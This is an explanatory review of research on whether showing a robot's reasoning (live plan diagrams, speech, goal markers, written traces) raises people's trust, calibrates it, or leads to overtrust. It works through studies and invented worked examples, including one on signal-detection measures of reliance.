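# Robot transparency, trust and utility: does showing a robot's reasoning make people trust it more?

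## What transparency, trust and utility mean for a robot

Robot transparency is the extent to which a robot's internal state and decision-making are accessible to the person dealing with it. A care robot that turns away from a patient and rolls towards the door may be fetching medicine, heading for its charger or malfunctioning, and the patient can't tell which. Engineers can add a screen, a voice or a marker to indicate what the robot is doing. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) ask how such additions affect people's trust in a robot and its usefulness, or utility. They start from the expectation that making a robot more transparent allows people to trust it more, which increases its utility.

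They give two reasons to doubt this. First, people may need trust only where transparency is missing. Someone who can inspect every step of a robot's plan does not have to take the robot on trust. If so, a display could work perfectly without changing how much people trust the robot. Second, transparency may reduce the usefulness of robots whose job includes winning trust, especially companions.

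Wortham and Theodorou called the relationship complex and the argument about companions a hypothesis. In a 2016 workshop paper of the same title, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson had objected to the claim that people cannot benefit from robots they do not trust, because people deal every day with others they do not fully trust. The 2017 version repeats this objection in softer words and adds that it may matter more whether people trust a robot to the right degree. By that standard, a display that raises trust is an improvement only if the robot warrants more trust.

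### Trust, reliance and reliability

Any effect a display has on trust comes through the person's mental model, their working idea of what the robot is trying to do and how it decides. The model can be wrong about how the robot works and still be useful if it predicts the robot's behaviour. People without one have to guess. Wortham and Theodorou describe a 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds in an American community hospital, where nursing staff kept asking whether the robot was behaving normally or whether they had done something wrong, and some people mistook correct behaviour for a fault. Later work suggests that a display can reduce such guessing. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) found that people steering a robot arm by joystick made fewer corrections when an interface indicated which object the robot had inferred as their target.

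Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot. Reliance is what the person does, whether they accept, check or override the robot's action. This definition of trust follows one that Roger Mayer and colleagues gave in 1995 for trust between people. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See instead described trust as the attitude that leads to willingness, and reliance as a behaviour that trust only guides. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to use a system that they do not much trust.

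Neither term indicates whether the trust is deserved. Calibrated trust is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust means depending on the robot more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) means depending on it less. Lee and See give real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

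Lee and See distinguish three aspects of appropriate trust. Calibration, in their narrower sense, is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how capable it is. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. Someone who correctly believes that a robot is right four times in five has well-calibrated trust but may still not know when it is likely to be wrong.

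Utility is how well the robot serves its purpose. That purpose may be finishing a task, cooperating or providing companionship, so displaying reasoning in the same way could make one robot more useful and another less useful.

### Ways of showing reasons

A reasoning display is any screen, speech, marker or text that shows a person the robot's goals, reasons or plans. Four forms recur in the research:

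- A live plan diagram draws the robot's plan as a chart whose elements blink as the control software calls them, a design that Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, recommended for less technical users.
- Speech puts the robot's state into words, as when the arm in the experiment by Belsare and colleagues announced that it was 60 per cent confident that the user wanted the bottle and 40 per cent that they wanted the cup.
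- A goal marker is a box on the camera picture, or some similar sign, around the object that the robot is about to reach for.
- Written reasoning comes from some vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements, and that can also write a reasoning trace, a text produced before or after the choice of action.

All of these leave things out. Theodorou and colleagues note that a robot running on a reactive plan, which chooses its next step from sensor readings, may call elements of the plan thousands of times a minute, far too many to report by voice. This weakens the first of the two doubts from 2017. Trust might well become unnecessary under complete transparency, but no user gets it. Users still have to trust the display and whatever it omits.

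Showing a robot's reasons is also different from disclosing that it is a machine, which doesn't tell a patient why the robot has stopped in the doorway. The EPSRC Principles of Robotics, British guidance from 2011, state that a robot's "machine nature" should be transparent. Theodorou and colleagues observe that technical documentation on a website could satisfy that wording, but they wanted users to be able to ask a robot, while it runs, for its goals, progress, sensor readings, reliability and any unexpected events.

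### An invented example

A person's trust in a robot can rise without their judgement improving, as a made-up example shows. The robot proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The person judges three such sets, one without a display, one with display A and one with display B.

| | Right actions accepted (of 80) | Wrong actions accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Gap between the two rates |
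|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 72 | 15 points |
| Display A | 76 (95%) | 19 (95%) | 95 | 0 points |
| Display B | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76 | 70 points |

Display A might be a fluent spoken justification that sounds equally convincing whether or not the robot has picked the right object. Display B might be a marker that lets the person see, before the arm moves, that it will reach for the wrong cup. With A, total acceptance rises from 72 to 95, but the person now accepts wrong actions as often as right ones. With B, total acceptance rises only to 76, but the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong actions grows from 15 percentage points to 70. If the person's stated trust follows total acceptance, it rises more with A, even though B is more helpful.

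"Helps" here means helps the person tell right actions from wrong ones, which is only part of utility. Suppose the robot does not carry out rejected actions. Display A then yields the most tasks done properly, with 76 against 72 for display B and 60 for no display. But it also lets through 19 wrong actions, against 4 under B and 12 with no display. If each wrong action cancels the value of *w* right ones, display A is worth 76 − 19*w*, display B 72 − 4*w* and no display 60 − 12*w*. B is worth more than A once *w* passes 4/15, or about 0.27, and A is worth less than no display once *w* passes 16/7, or about 2.3. For a robot that sorts recycling, *w* may be below 0.27, but for one that hands out medicines it is surely higher.

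Research on AI advice, where the machine recommends but does not act, has a standard way of separating the two effects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, re-analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They call the rate at which people follow correct advice the hit rate, *H*, and the rate at which they follow incorrect advice the false-alarm rate, *F*. Signal detection theory uses these rates to calculate discrimination, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and general readiness to accept, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve and a negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting. For the invented robot, *d′* is 0.42 without a display, 0 with A and 2.12 with B, while *c* goes from −0.46 without a display to −1.64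 with A and −0.22 with B. Display B makes the person slightly less inclined to accept, but total acceptances still rise because most of the robot's actions should be accepted.

In the real data, people who had first reached a different answer from the machine's switched to its advice in 34 per cent of cases when it was correct and 20 per cent when it was incorrect, a gap of only 14 points. (The likeness to the no-display row is a coincidence, because the invented rates cover all actions, not only disagreements.) Berger and colleagues also found that where the machine is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad. Display A can therefore still be useful, but it is a bad way to catch errors, which is usually the reason for keeping a person in charge.

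### Ratings and records of behaviour

Much of the evidence on trust in robots comes from questionnaires, and the questions vary a good deal. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 articles and found that ten did not define trust. Nine measured it with questions written for the study, seven used a validated scale, and eight combined measures. The exact counts deserve some caution because the preprint is rough, and its introduction begins with a stray paragraph about a sales-forecasting competition.

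Even a well-made trust scale can't show whether people trust a robot in the right situations, and better wording would not fix this. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) has people rate four statements from 1 to 7, including that the robot system is reliable and that they can trust it, and averages the four answers. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to profile how much each user trusts robots in general. But in the invented example, the person using display A has let 95 actions go ahead and has little reason to rate the robot poorly. After display B, they have caught 16 mistakes and may well rate the robot as less reliable than before, though they are now using it far better. An average of 5 could come from someone who trusts the robot moderately with every action, or from someone who trusts it completely with bottles and not at all with glasses.

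Other scales use different questions but have the same problem. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two, one with an item on what percentage of the time the robot was reliable and another with an item on whether the way the robot moved made the person uneasy. A researcher can at least compare the percentage with the robot's actual reliability, but a person could correctly answer 80 for the invented robot and still have accepted all 20 of its errors.

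Researchers also cannot assume that trust ratings reflect how people behave. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust ratings and dependence on automation. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so those who said they trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In later work on AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined 22 studies and concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

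Counting what people do is better, but a simple count of accepted actions can hide a change in errors. A person accepts 72 per cent of actions without a display and 76 per cent with B, but those figures don't show that the number of wrong actions accepted fell from 12 to 4. The researcher has to know which actions were right, and then count over-reliance (accepting wrong ones) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) separately. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also record the person's own answer before the machine gives its advice, since someone who agrees with correct advice may have known the answer already. This is easier to do with a diagnosis on a screen than with an arm that is already moving. Belsare and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by telling their 25 participants in advance which objects to move and where. They could then use the logs to compare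 the robot's inferred goal with the set one, and they measured what people felt with a 7-point questionnaire after each condition.

Researchers who accept these distinctions still disagree about what reasoning displays do and what they are for. Some hold that visible reasoning builds deserved trust, as with display B, because people who can see why a robot acts learn where it is reliable. Others expect an effect closer to display A's, where visible reasoning persuades people to trust too much, because a plausible reason can make a wrong action as acceptable as a right one. A third view is that transparency makes some robots less useful, because their value lies partly in how people feel towards them. A fourth is that makers owe people transparency whatever it does to trust, so neither ratings nor acceptance rates could settle whether to provide it.

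## The case that visible reasoning earns deserved trust

The argument that showing a robot's reasoning builds deserved trust starts with the idea that it helps people predict what the robot will do. Suppose a care robot rolls towards the door, and its screen shows that it is going to fetch the patient's eight o'clock medicine. The patient can now predict that it will go to the dispensary and come back with a bottle. If it turns into the lounge instead, they have reason to think something has gone wrong. Without the screen, they would have nothing to compare its movements with.

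Reasons let the patient catch errors that watching the robot move would not reveal. If the screen adds that the prescription is due at eight, the patient may remember that the doctor stopped it yesterday and realise that the robot is acting on out-of-date information. A forecast helps the patient plan. If the screen estimates five minutes for the trip but warns that the lift may be a problem, the patient can decide whether to wait or ring for a nurse.

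Over several weeks, the patient may also learn that the robot's errands on their own floor go well but those involving the lift often fail. They then let the robot fetch things from down the corridor and ask a nurse for anything upstairs. Their trust has risen in one situation and fallen in the other, so it matches the robot's reliability better, even if their average trust has not changed.

Visible reasoning earns deserved trust only if the display reflects what actually determines the robot's behavior, and the person has time to read it and some knowledge of their own to check it against.

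### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned this argument into a scheme for designing displays in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The scheme builds on situation awareness, a psychological term for knowing what is going on around you. Mica Endsley (1995) divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. The Army model specifies what a person needs to know about the robot at three similar levels. Level 1 is the robot's goal, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

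A hypothetical example shows how the levels differ. An operator supervises several drones using planning software, which must choose one to inspect a bridge. The software proposes drone B, although drone A is closer. Chen and colleagues describe display elements like those in this example for each level.

| Level | What the operator sees | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and action | The bridge as B's destination, a dashed line for its route, its fuel and speed | Predict where B will go and notice if it strays |
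| 2. Reasoning | A large icon for A, which would arrive first, but a faded one, because A lacks the right camera; coloured blocks showing that B has enough fuel | Understand why the closer drone is staying behind |
| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Arrival in 12 minutes, a wide margin around the last stretch of the route, a red mark against an old weather report | Judge whether the plan is still a good one |

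With only level 1, the operator might well mistakenly override the software and send A. Level 2 helps prevent that. Level 3 helps prevent the operator from accepting a bad plan, since an operator who has just heard about high winds at the bridge can see that the plan relies on an older forecast and reject it. Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not have to build on each other. Someone in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its likely result.

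The Army group applied the same scheme to a ground robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Its map had icons for hazards, such as rough ground that might make the robot overheat, for advantages, such as a clear line of sight, and for information the robot lacked. A blue icon with a mobile-phone tower meant that the robot needed more information about signal strength before it took a route. People can help most by filling gaps like this, which a display would hide if it gave only the reasons in favour of a plan.

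Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether people accept the machine's correct suggestions and override its incorrect ones, the two measures on which displays A and B differed in the invented example of 100 actions. They also consider a case that the example left out, in which a person rightly rejects a suggestion but replaces it with another wrong one.

They also write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If a display reveals that a robot is unreliable, people should trust the robot less. This makes their position much stronger than the claim that openness increases trust, but it also means that higher trust ratings alone are not evidence for it.

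Level 3 is the hardest to get right, because people are bad at reading probabilities. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues describe a 2013 air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues, in which showing uncertainty with colours and symbols worked better than giving the software's probability estimate, even when the estimate came with the logic behind it. Adding the projected flight path did not make people significantly more accurate. Chen and colleagues also expected workload to rise with transparency, because operators would have more to read, though they thought forecasts might offset some of this by sparing operators some calculation.

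### Better decisions with a fallible planner

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the idea on people playing the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles (UxVs). For every mission, planning software offered a main recommendation and an alternative. Each participant did three blocks of eight missions, each at a different level of transparency. In every block, the software was wrong on three missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

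Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency. Response time did not rise, and neither did workload, whether participants reported it or researchers measured it objectively. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance and the calibration of trust but made people slower and busier, so this result was better than expected from the Army group's own model.

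The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in performance. The software was right five out of eight times at every level of transparency, so people trusted it more even though it was no more reliable. That is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before, or if the extra trust went mainly to its good plans.

Performance is better evidence, but a single score can still mislead. Suppose an operator reviews five correct plans and three incorrect ones, and finds the right alternative whenever they reject an incorrect plan. With one display, they accept three correct plans and one incorrect plan, and get five missions right. With a fuller display, they accept all five correct plans and two incorrect ones, and get six right. Their score and their trust have both risen, but they now accept two incorrect plans instead of one.

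Separate counts of correct acceptances and correct rejections would rule this out. The Army group did claim that both calibration and performance improved. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers user tests of both the soldiers' robot and the vehicle planner, reported that people calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased.

Other tests by the group suggest that people do not always like the displays that help them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability appeared to fall when the interface for managing unmanned vehicles showed uncertainty, but performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further and, like Mercado and colleagues, that greater transparency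 need not increase workload.

These results are encouraging for the view that transparency earns deserved trust. Showing people where a plan may fail should make them more careful with it, and there is no reason to expect them to enjoy that or rate the machine more highly. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) reviewed the work in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* and concluded that the model was still effective for calibrating trust. Chen had helped devise the model, so replications by other groups would carry more weight.

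### Which explanations raise trust

An operator on a mission has good reason to study a robot's display. Other researchers have asked which kinds of explanation raise trust among people who are only watching a robot or doing something simple with it. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019, *Science Robotics*) describes a robot that learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, including some that were new to it. One of the two main parts of its software predicted actions from touch, using the forces involved in opening a bottle, and the other had learned the usual order of the steps.

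Researchers compared live displays of the robot's steps, of the forces, and of both together with a written summary and with no explanation. Comprehensive live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust more than the summary did. This fits the argument for visible reasoning, since a live display lets people follow a decision as the robot makes it, while a summary only gives them the conclusion.

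But the explanations that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the software that contributed most to the robot's success. People may trust what they can follow, and a sequence of named steps is easier to follow than a picture of forces, whichever matters more for getting the cap off. Someone who has seen a sensible list of steps may therefore trust a robot whose grip is about to fail. Edmonds and colleagues concluded that designers should combine parts that help the robot do the task with parts that help people trust it. This is sound advice for winning trust, but it does not ensure that the robot deserves it.

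Later research on spoken reasoning was less favourable. A group at the University of Palermo gave Pepper, a humanoid robot, an audible version of inner speech, the silent talk that people direct at themselves. In Pipitone and Chella (2021), *What robots want?*, a person asks Pepper to help lay a table. When the person tells it to put the napkin on the fork, Pepper says aloud that it has to place the napkin there, asks itself what etiquette requires, and answers that the napkin belongs on the plate. It then asks the person whether they really want the napkin on the fork and, if they do, puts it there. The talk is part of how the robot decides, because its software uses each spoken sentence to find the next one.

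With inner speech the robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, against 18 of 30 without it. The participant judged 28 of the trials with inner speech transparent, against 12 of those without it. Inner speech also slowed the robot, which took about 59 seconds on average to start the action instead of 4. The experiment had only one participant and did not measure trust. The comparison also gave inner speech an advantage, because the talking robot could ask the person what to do when it met a conflict. The silent robot stopped or broke the rule, and the researchers counted either as a failure. It might have done as well if it had been programmed to ask a single question.

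The group then studied trust directly in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021). Twenty-seven people laid a virtual table on a tablet with the talking robot, and their average trust score rose from 65.70 before the session to 68.91 after it. The pandemic had kept the researchers from recruiting a control group, and they acknowledged that simply meeting the robot might have caused the rise.

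A controlled experiment provides no evidence that hearing a robot's reasoning made people trust it more. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who heard the robot reason aloud ("inner speech") with 18 who heard only its ordinary replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose by 8.9 points with inner speech and by 8.6 without it. None of the participants had met a robot in person before, and the researchers attributed the rise partly to novelty. The groups were small and uneven, because many people in the control group dropped out, and the reported figures do not exclude a difference of about six points in either direction.

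Participants who heard Pepper's inner speech rated the robot as more lifelike and more intelligent afterwards, while the control group did not. To make sure that everyone heard the same things, the researchers had replaced the original process with prepared sentences, each triggered by a particular event. For instance, while moving a knife, the robot remarked that knives are dangerous and then that a knife could not hurt a robot. Such comments give the robot some character but do not help people predict when it will make a mistake. The researchers also point out that the task involved no risk, so participants had little reason to work out how far they could depend on the robot. Although the experiment is a fair test of whether a talkative robot wins more trust, it is therefore a weak test of whether useful reasons help people judge the robot.

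### Justified trust and a robot guide dog

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that robots should aim for "justified trust". It considers trust justified when a robot's actual abilities meet people's expectations and the robot communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. It is a position paper and contains no experiment.

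The main point Mazzola and colleagues add is that the robot also has to understand the person. A robot that can follow someone's gaze and infer what they are trying to do can choose what to explain and when, and can give a developer more detail than a patient. They recommend combining speech with graphics and with movements that make the robot's aim obvious, partly because long spoken explanations interrupt what people are doing. They warn that a robot with good social skills but little transparency can lead people to trust it blindly. They also accept that explanations written by language models may be convincing but wrong, or may not reflect how the robot reached its decision.

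A robot guide dog suits this approach because its users often cannot see why it has changed direction. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) fitted a four-legged robot with a harness handle and a speaker. A language model turned data from the robot's camera and route planner into spoken phrases of about eight words, such as a warning about a chair on the left. Twelve people followed the robot along an indoor corridor. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

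Each participant tried three settings. One described only obstacles, every three seconds. Another added the robot's planned path at the same pace. The third also included the path, but used a longer sequence of camera frames and gave explanations every two seconds. After each walk, participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations on five-point scales.

The setting with the path and the slower pace scored best. Average satisfaction was 3.74, against 3.26 for the faster setting and 3.30 for obstacles alone, though only the difference from the faster setting remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Average trust was 3.81 in the slower setting and 3.49 in the faster one, but that difference was not significant after the correction. Participants said that they liked hearing about an obstacle together with what the robot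 would do about it, and that their trust grew when the robot then did it. This is the prediction and confirmation that the argument describes. Sighted participants found the faster setting excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded, which is a reason to include more people like them in the next study.

The correlation between satisfaction and trust was 0.949, where 1 would be a perfect match. Young and colleagues take this to suggest that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaires, since the trust questions also asked about the robot's communication, and people who give generous ratings tend to do so throughout. Participants who already trusted the robot may also have been more pleased with what it said. Because every rated walk included explanations, the study cannot show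 whether people would have trusted a silent robot less.

Even if good explanations caused the trust, the correlation would not show that the robot deserved it. The robot sometimes announced a turn that did not exist, though only in the two settings that used the planned path, one of which had the highest ratings. Some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams, which the camera software did not detect. One sighted participant noticed that the robot's announcements did not match where it went, and was less satisfied as a result. But both blind or visually impaired participants praised how definite the robot sounded, and one said it "wasn't guessing". Under the Army model, the robot would indicate when it was uncertain, which might have made it more useful to these participants but less reassuring.

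To find out whether the trust was deserved, the researchers would have had to record which announcements were true and whether people followed the true ones and hesitated at the false ones. The operators in the 2016 experiment could compare the software's plan with the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A person holding the harness who cannot see the corridor can prepare for a turn when the robot announces one, but may not be able to tell that the announcement is false until the robot walks straight on.

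## The case that visible reasoning persuades people to trust too much

The people who followed the guide dog could tell that its announcements sounded definite, even when they could not confirm them. Those who expect visible reasoning to cause overtrust think that people judge most explanations by how they sound. Checking a reason takes effort, because the person has to follow it, recall what they know about the situation and compare the two, often while the robot is already moving. It is much easier to notice that the reason sounds sensible and conclude that the robot is competent.

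Suppose a kitchen robot says it is putting a heavy pan in the bottom cupboard because heavy things are safer near the floor. The reason is good, so the person lets it continue. The robot then says it is putting a bowl in the oven because the bowl is heatproof, but it has misread the label and the bowl is plastic. The person could catch the mistake by looking at the bowl, but if they have only learned that the robot gives sensible reasons, they will let it continue again. The explanations have then made them more willing to accept any action, right or wrong, as with display A in the invented example.

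To test whether visible reasoning makes people trust robots too much, researchers need to compare how many wrong actions people accept with and without explanations. Showing that people follow robots too readily is not enough, because they may do so even when the robot explains nothing.

### Following a robot that gives no reasons

The best-known evidence that people trust robots too much comes from *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Each participant first followed a robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot guided badly. Researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot directed them to an exit, although they could also have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier.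 In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had entered.

The participants knew they were in a study, and some may have assumed the organisers would not let a robot lead them into danger. Even so, the experiment is a warning to designers. If people already follow a robot that has just made mistakes, a useful display has to make them less willing to follow it when they shouldn't, and a reassuring explanation would make them more willing.

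Later work suggests that people take a robot's record into account, but that its manner can make up for a poor record. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that held the key to a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which either searched well or found only one useful cube, and was either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed students on their turns, ran and hopped when they found a useful cube, and lowered its head when they did not.

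Each student then solved nine visual reasoning puzzles, seeing the dog's answer to each before giving their own. The dog was wrong on five. Students whose dog had searched badly and ignored them copied relatively few of these wrong answers. Students whose dog had searched just as badly but paid attention to them copied about as many as those whose dog had searched well. The difference in copying between the two groups with bad searchers was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), but their trust ratings differed clearly in the same direction. The researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. One student with the attentive but unsuccessful dog said that it "made me feel that I could count on it".

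The dog never explained anything, so the experiment supports only one step of the argument, that people infer a robot's ability from unrelated behaviour. Hopping about when someone finds a cube is no evidence that a robot can solve abstract puzzles. A fluent explanation might mislead people even more easily, since it at least appears to be about the task, but Manor and colleagues did not test that.

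### Empty reasons and plausible ones

An explanation that contains no information offers a cleaner test, because any trust it produces must come from something other than its content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested such explanations in software that recommended meals. They split 30 people into three groups, which received real explanations, no explanations, or "placebic" ones, which were phrased as reasons but gave no useful information. People reported similar levels of trust with real and placebic explanations. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite this result as a sign that explanations can create unwarranted confidence.

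The experiment had about ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between real and empty explanations. It also measured how people felt about a meal recommender, and they might read a reason more carefully before accepting medicine from a machine.

Later research measured reliance, which is a better test of the argument than any trust rating. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied people using answers from language models. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as the argument predicts. However, the answers came from software, and nobody had to judge a physical action.

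But people do not accept every reason. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. They analysed answers from 292 Americans who read a short scenario with a picture, in which either a person or a small humanoid robot offers a stranger a cookie and explains that some were left over from a meal with friends. In half of the scenarios, the offer also includes two dollars for anyone who eats one.

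On a seven-point scale, participants rated the explanation's plausibility at 5.45 on average when a person gave it and 2.75 when the robot did. Those who found it more plausible suspected fewer hidden motives, trusted the speaker more and were more willing to eat the cookie. Plausibility was as closely related to ratings of competence and reliability as to ratings of goodwill, although having eaten with friends is not evidence of a robot's competence.

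Most people noticed that the robot's reason was odd, which counts against the idea that any explanation is enough to gain trust. But they judged the reason by whether it fitted their idea of robots. The robot in the picture could not have eaten a meal, so the participants who found its story plausible were mistaken, and they tended to trust it more. A robot may therefore lose trust by giving absurd reasons but gain it by giving plausible false ones. This would be especially dangerous when reasoning traces do not reflect the decision they are meant to explain.

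The study cannot establish that plausibility caused the trust. Lebrun and colleagues measured how plausible people found a single explanation and did not compare a plausible explanation with an implausible one. Someone who likes robots may be more inclined both to believe the explanation and to accept the cookie.

### Blame and overtrust are different things

In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched videos of a talking family healthcare robot that manages a household's medicines. The robot tells a user that it is four o'clock and time for their medication, but the user remembers the time as five. When the user questions this, the less transparent robot only states the time. The more transparent one gives a detailed explanation with system records, including that someone used the family sharing account on an iPad. Participants imagined that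 they were the user, chose when to take the medication and suggested the most likely reason for the disagreement. The study is not evidence that transparency changes overtrust, though it is easy to mistake for it.

| | Less transparent robot (88 people) | More transparent robot (88 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed the user, for example for misremembering | 50% | 22% |
| Thought someone else had changed the robot's information | 5% | 35% |
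| Blamed the robot, for example for a malfunction | 20% | 19% |
| Chose the robot's time | 61 people (69%) | 52 people (59%) |

Transparency clearly changed whom people blamed, but it had no significant effect on whether they followed the robot or on their trust ratings. Among the 166 people who chose either four or five o'clock, 68 per cent chose the robot's time.

The two outcomes are easy to confuse because blame and behaviour were related. Of those who blamed the user, 87 per cent chose the robot's time, compared with 34 per cent of those who thought someone else had changed its information. Transparency moved people from the first explanation towards the second, so one might expect it to have made them more cautious. The number who followed the robot fell from 61 to 52, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The study does not support the claim that transparency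 increased overtrust, and a larger one might find that it reduced it.

Wang and colleagues interpret the general willingness to follow the robot as a tendency towards overtrust. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the scenario did not establish which time was correct, and someone who doubts their own memory may be wise to trust a written schedule. It is more worrying that 16 of the 35 participants who blamed the robot still chose its time. But they were choosing for a fictional patient, and real patients might call the pharmacy.

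### The argument against using explanations to calibrate trust

Afroogh and colleagues make the most general case against relying on explanations. In a position paper with nearly 50 authors from universities and companies, they criticize explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex AI models understandable to users. They focus on post-hoc explanations, which a system produces after the model has made its decision, often by using a simpler model to approximate the original.

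They argue that an explanation that captures everything a large neural network does would overwhelm most users, while one that users can follow has to leave out or distort much of what happened. Using a simpler model to explain the network does not solve the problem. If the simpler model matched the network completely, the network would already be understandable and need no explainer. If it does not match, users need to know where the two differ, which calls for another explanation, and so on. Users cannot see the gap, and many treat the explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The paper therefore lists the belief that explanations can calibrate trust among the field's "false assumptions". It recommends that experts test and certify what AI systems do, and that users be required to check advice actively before accepting it.

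An explanation can be useful without being complete, so the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. A street map leaves out almost everything about a city, but a driver can still use it to notice a wrong turn. A robot's explanation can also leave things out, as long as it includes the fact that would reveal the robot's mistake. The argument is also weaker against some of the displays in this field. Afroogh and colleagues exclude models that are understandable by design, and a live plan diagram doesn't need a second model to guess the robot's reasons. Their criticism applies more directly to a robot whose spoken reasons come from a language model that didn't help choose the action.

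Their evidence on trust is also more mixed than their conclusion. They rely mainly on Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, and quote its statement that people interpret explanations as "a general signal of competence". But that paper's experiment compared different ways of presenting an AI's advice and explanations. Its 199 participants made decisions about food, most of them with an AI's help. Some simply saw the AI's advice and explanations, while others used designs that made them think first, for example by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. These designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice. No group received the same advice without explanations, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether explanations caused overreliance. It does show that ordinary explanations left a good deal of overreliance that other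 designs could remove.

The experiment also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose between those designs based on a satisfaction survey would probably have picked one that let more errors through.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. They report that a biased AI model with explanations reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The original study, Jabbour and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), also tested the biased model without explanations, which reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. The small difference in favour of explanations was not statistically significant. The explanations failed to protect clinicians from the biased model, but they did not make clinicians more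 likely to follow it.

Another cited study supports the critics better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of flats with a statistical model's help. People who could see how the model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The model was simple enough to inspect directly, so the problem can arise even when an explanation does not distort what a system does. The researchers suspected that people were overloaded with information rather than persuaded by the model. Some operators have similarly become complacent when a display showed them more of a planner's reasoning. This is still overtrust, but a shorter display would address it, whereas people who are too impressed by a fluent explanation need some reason to doubt it.

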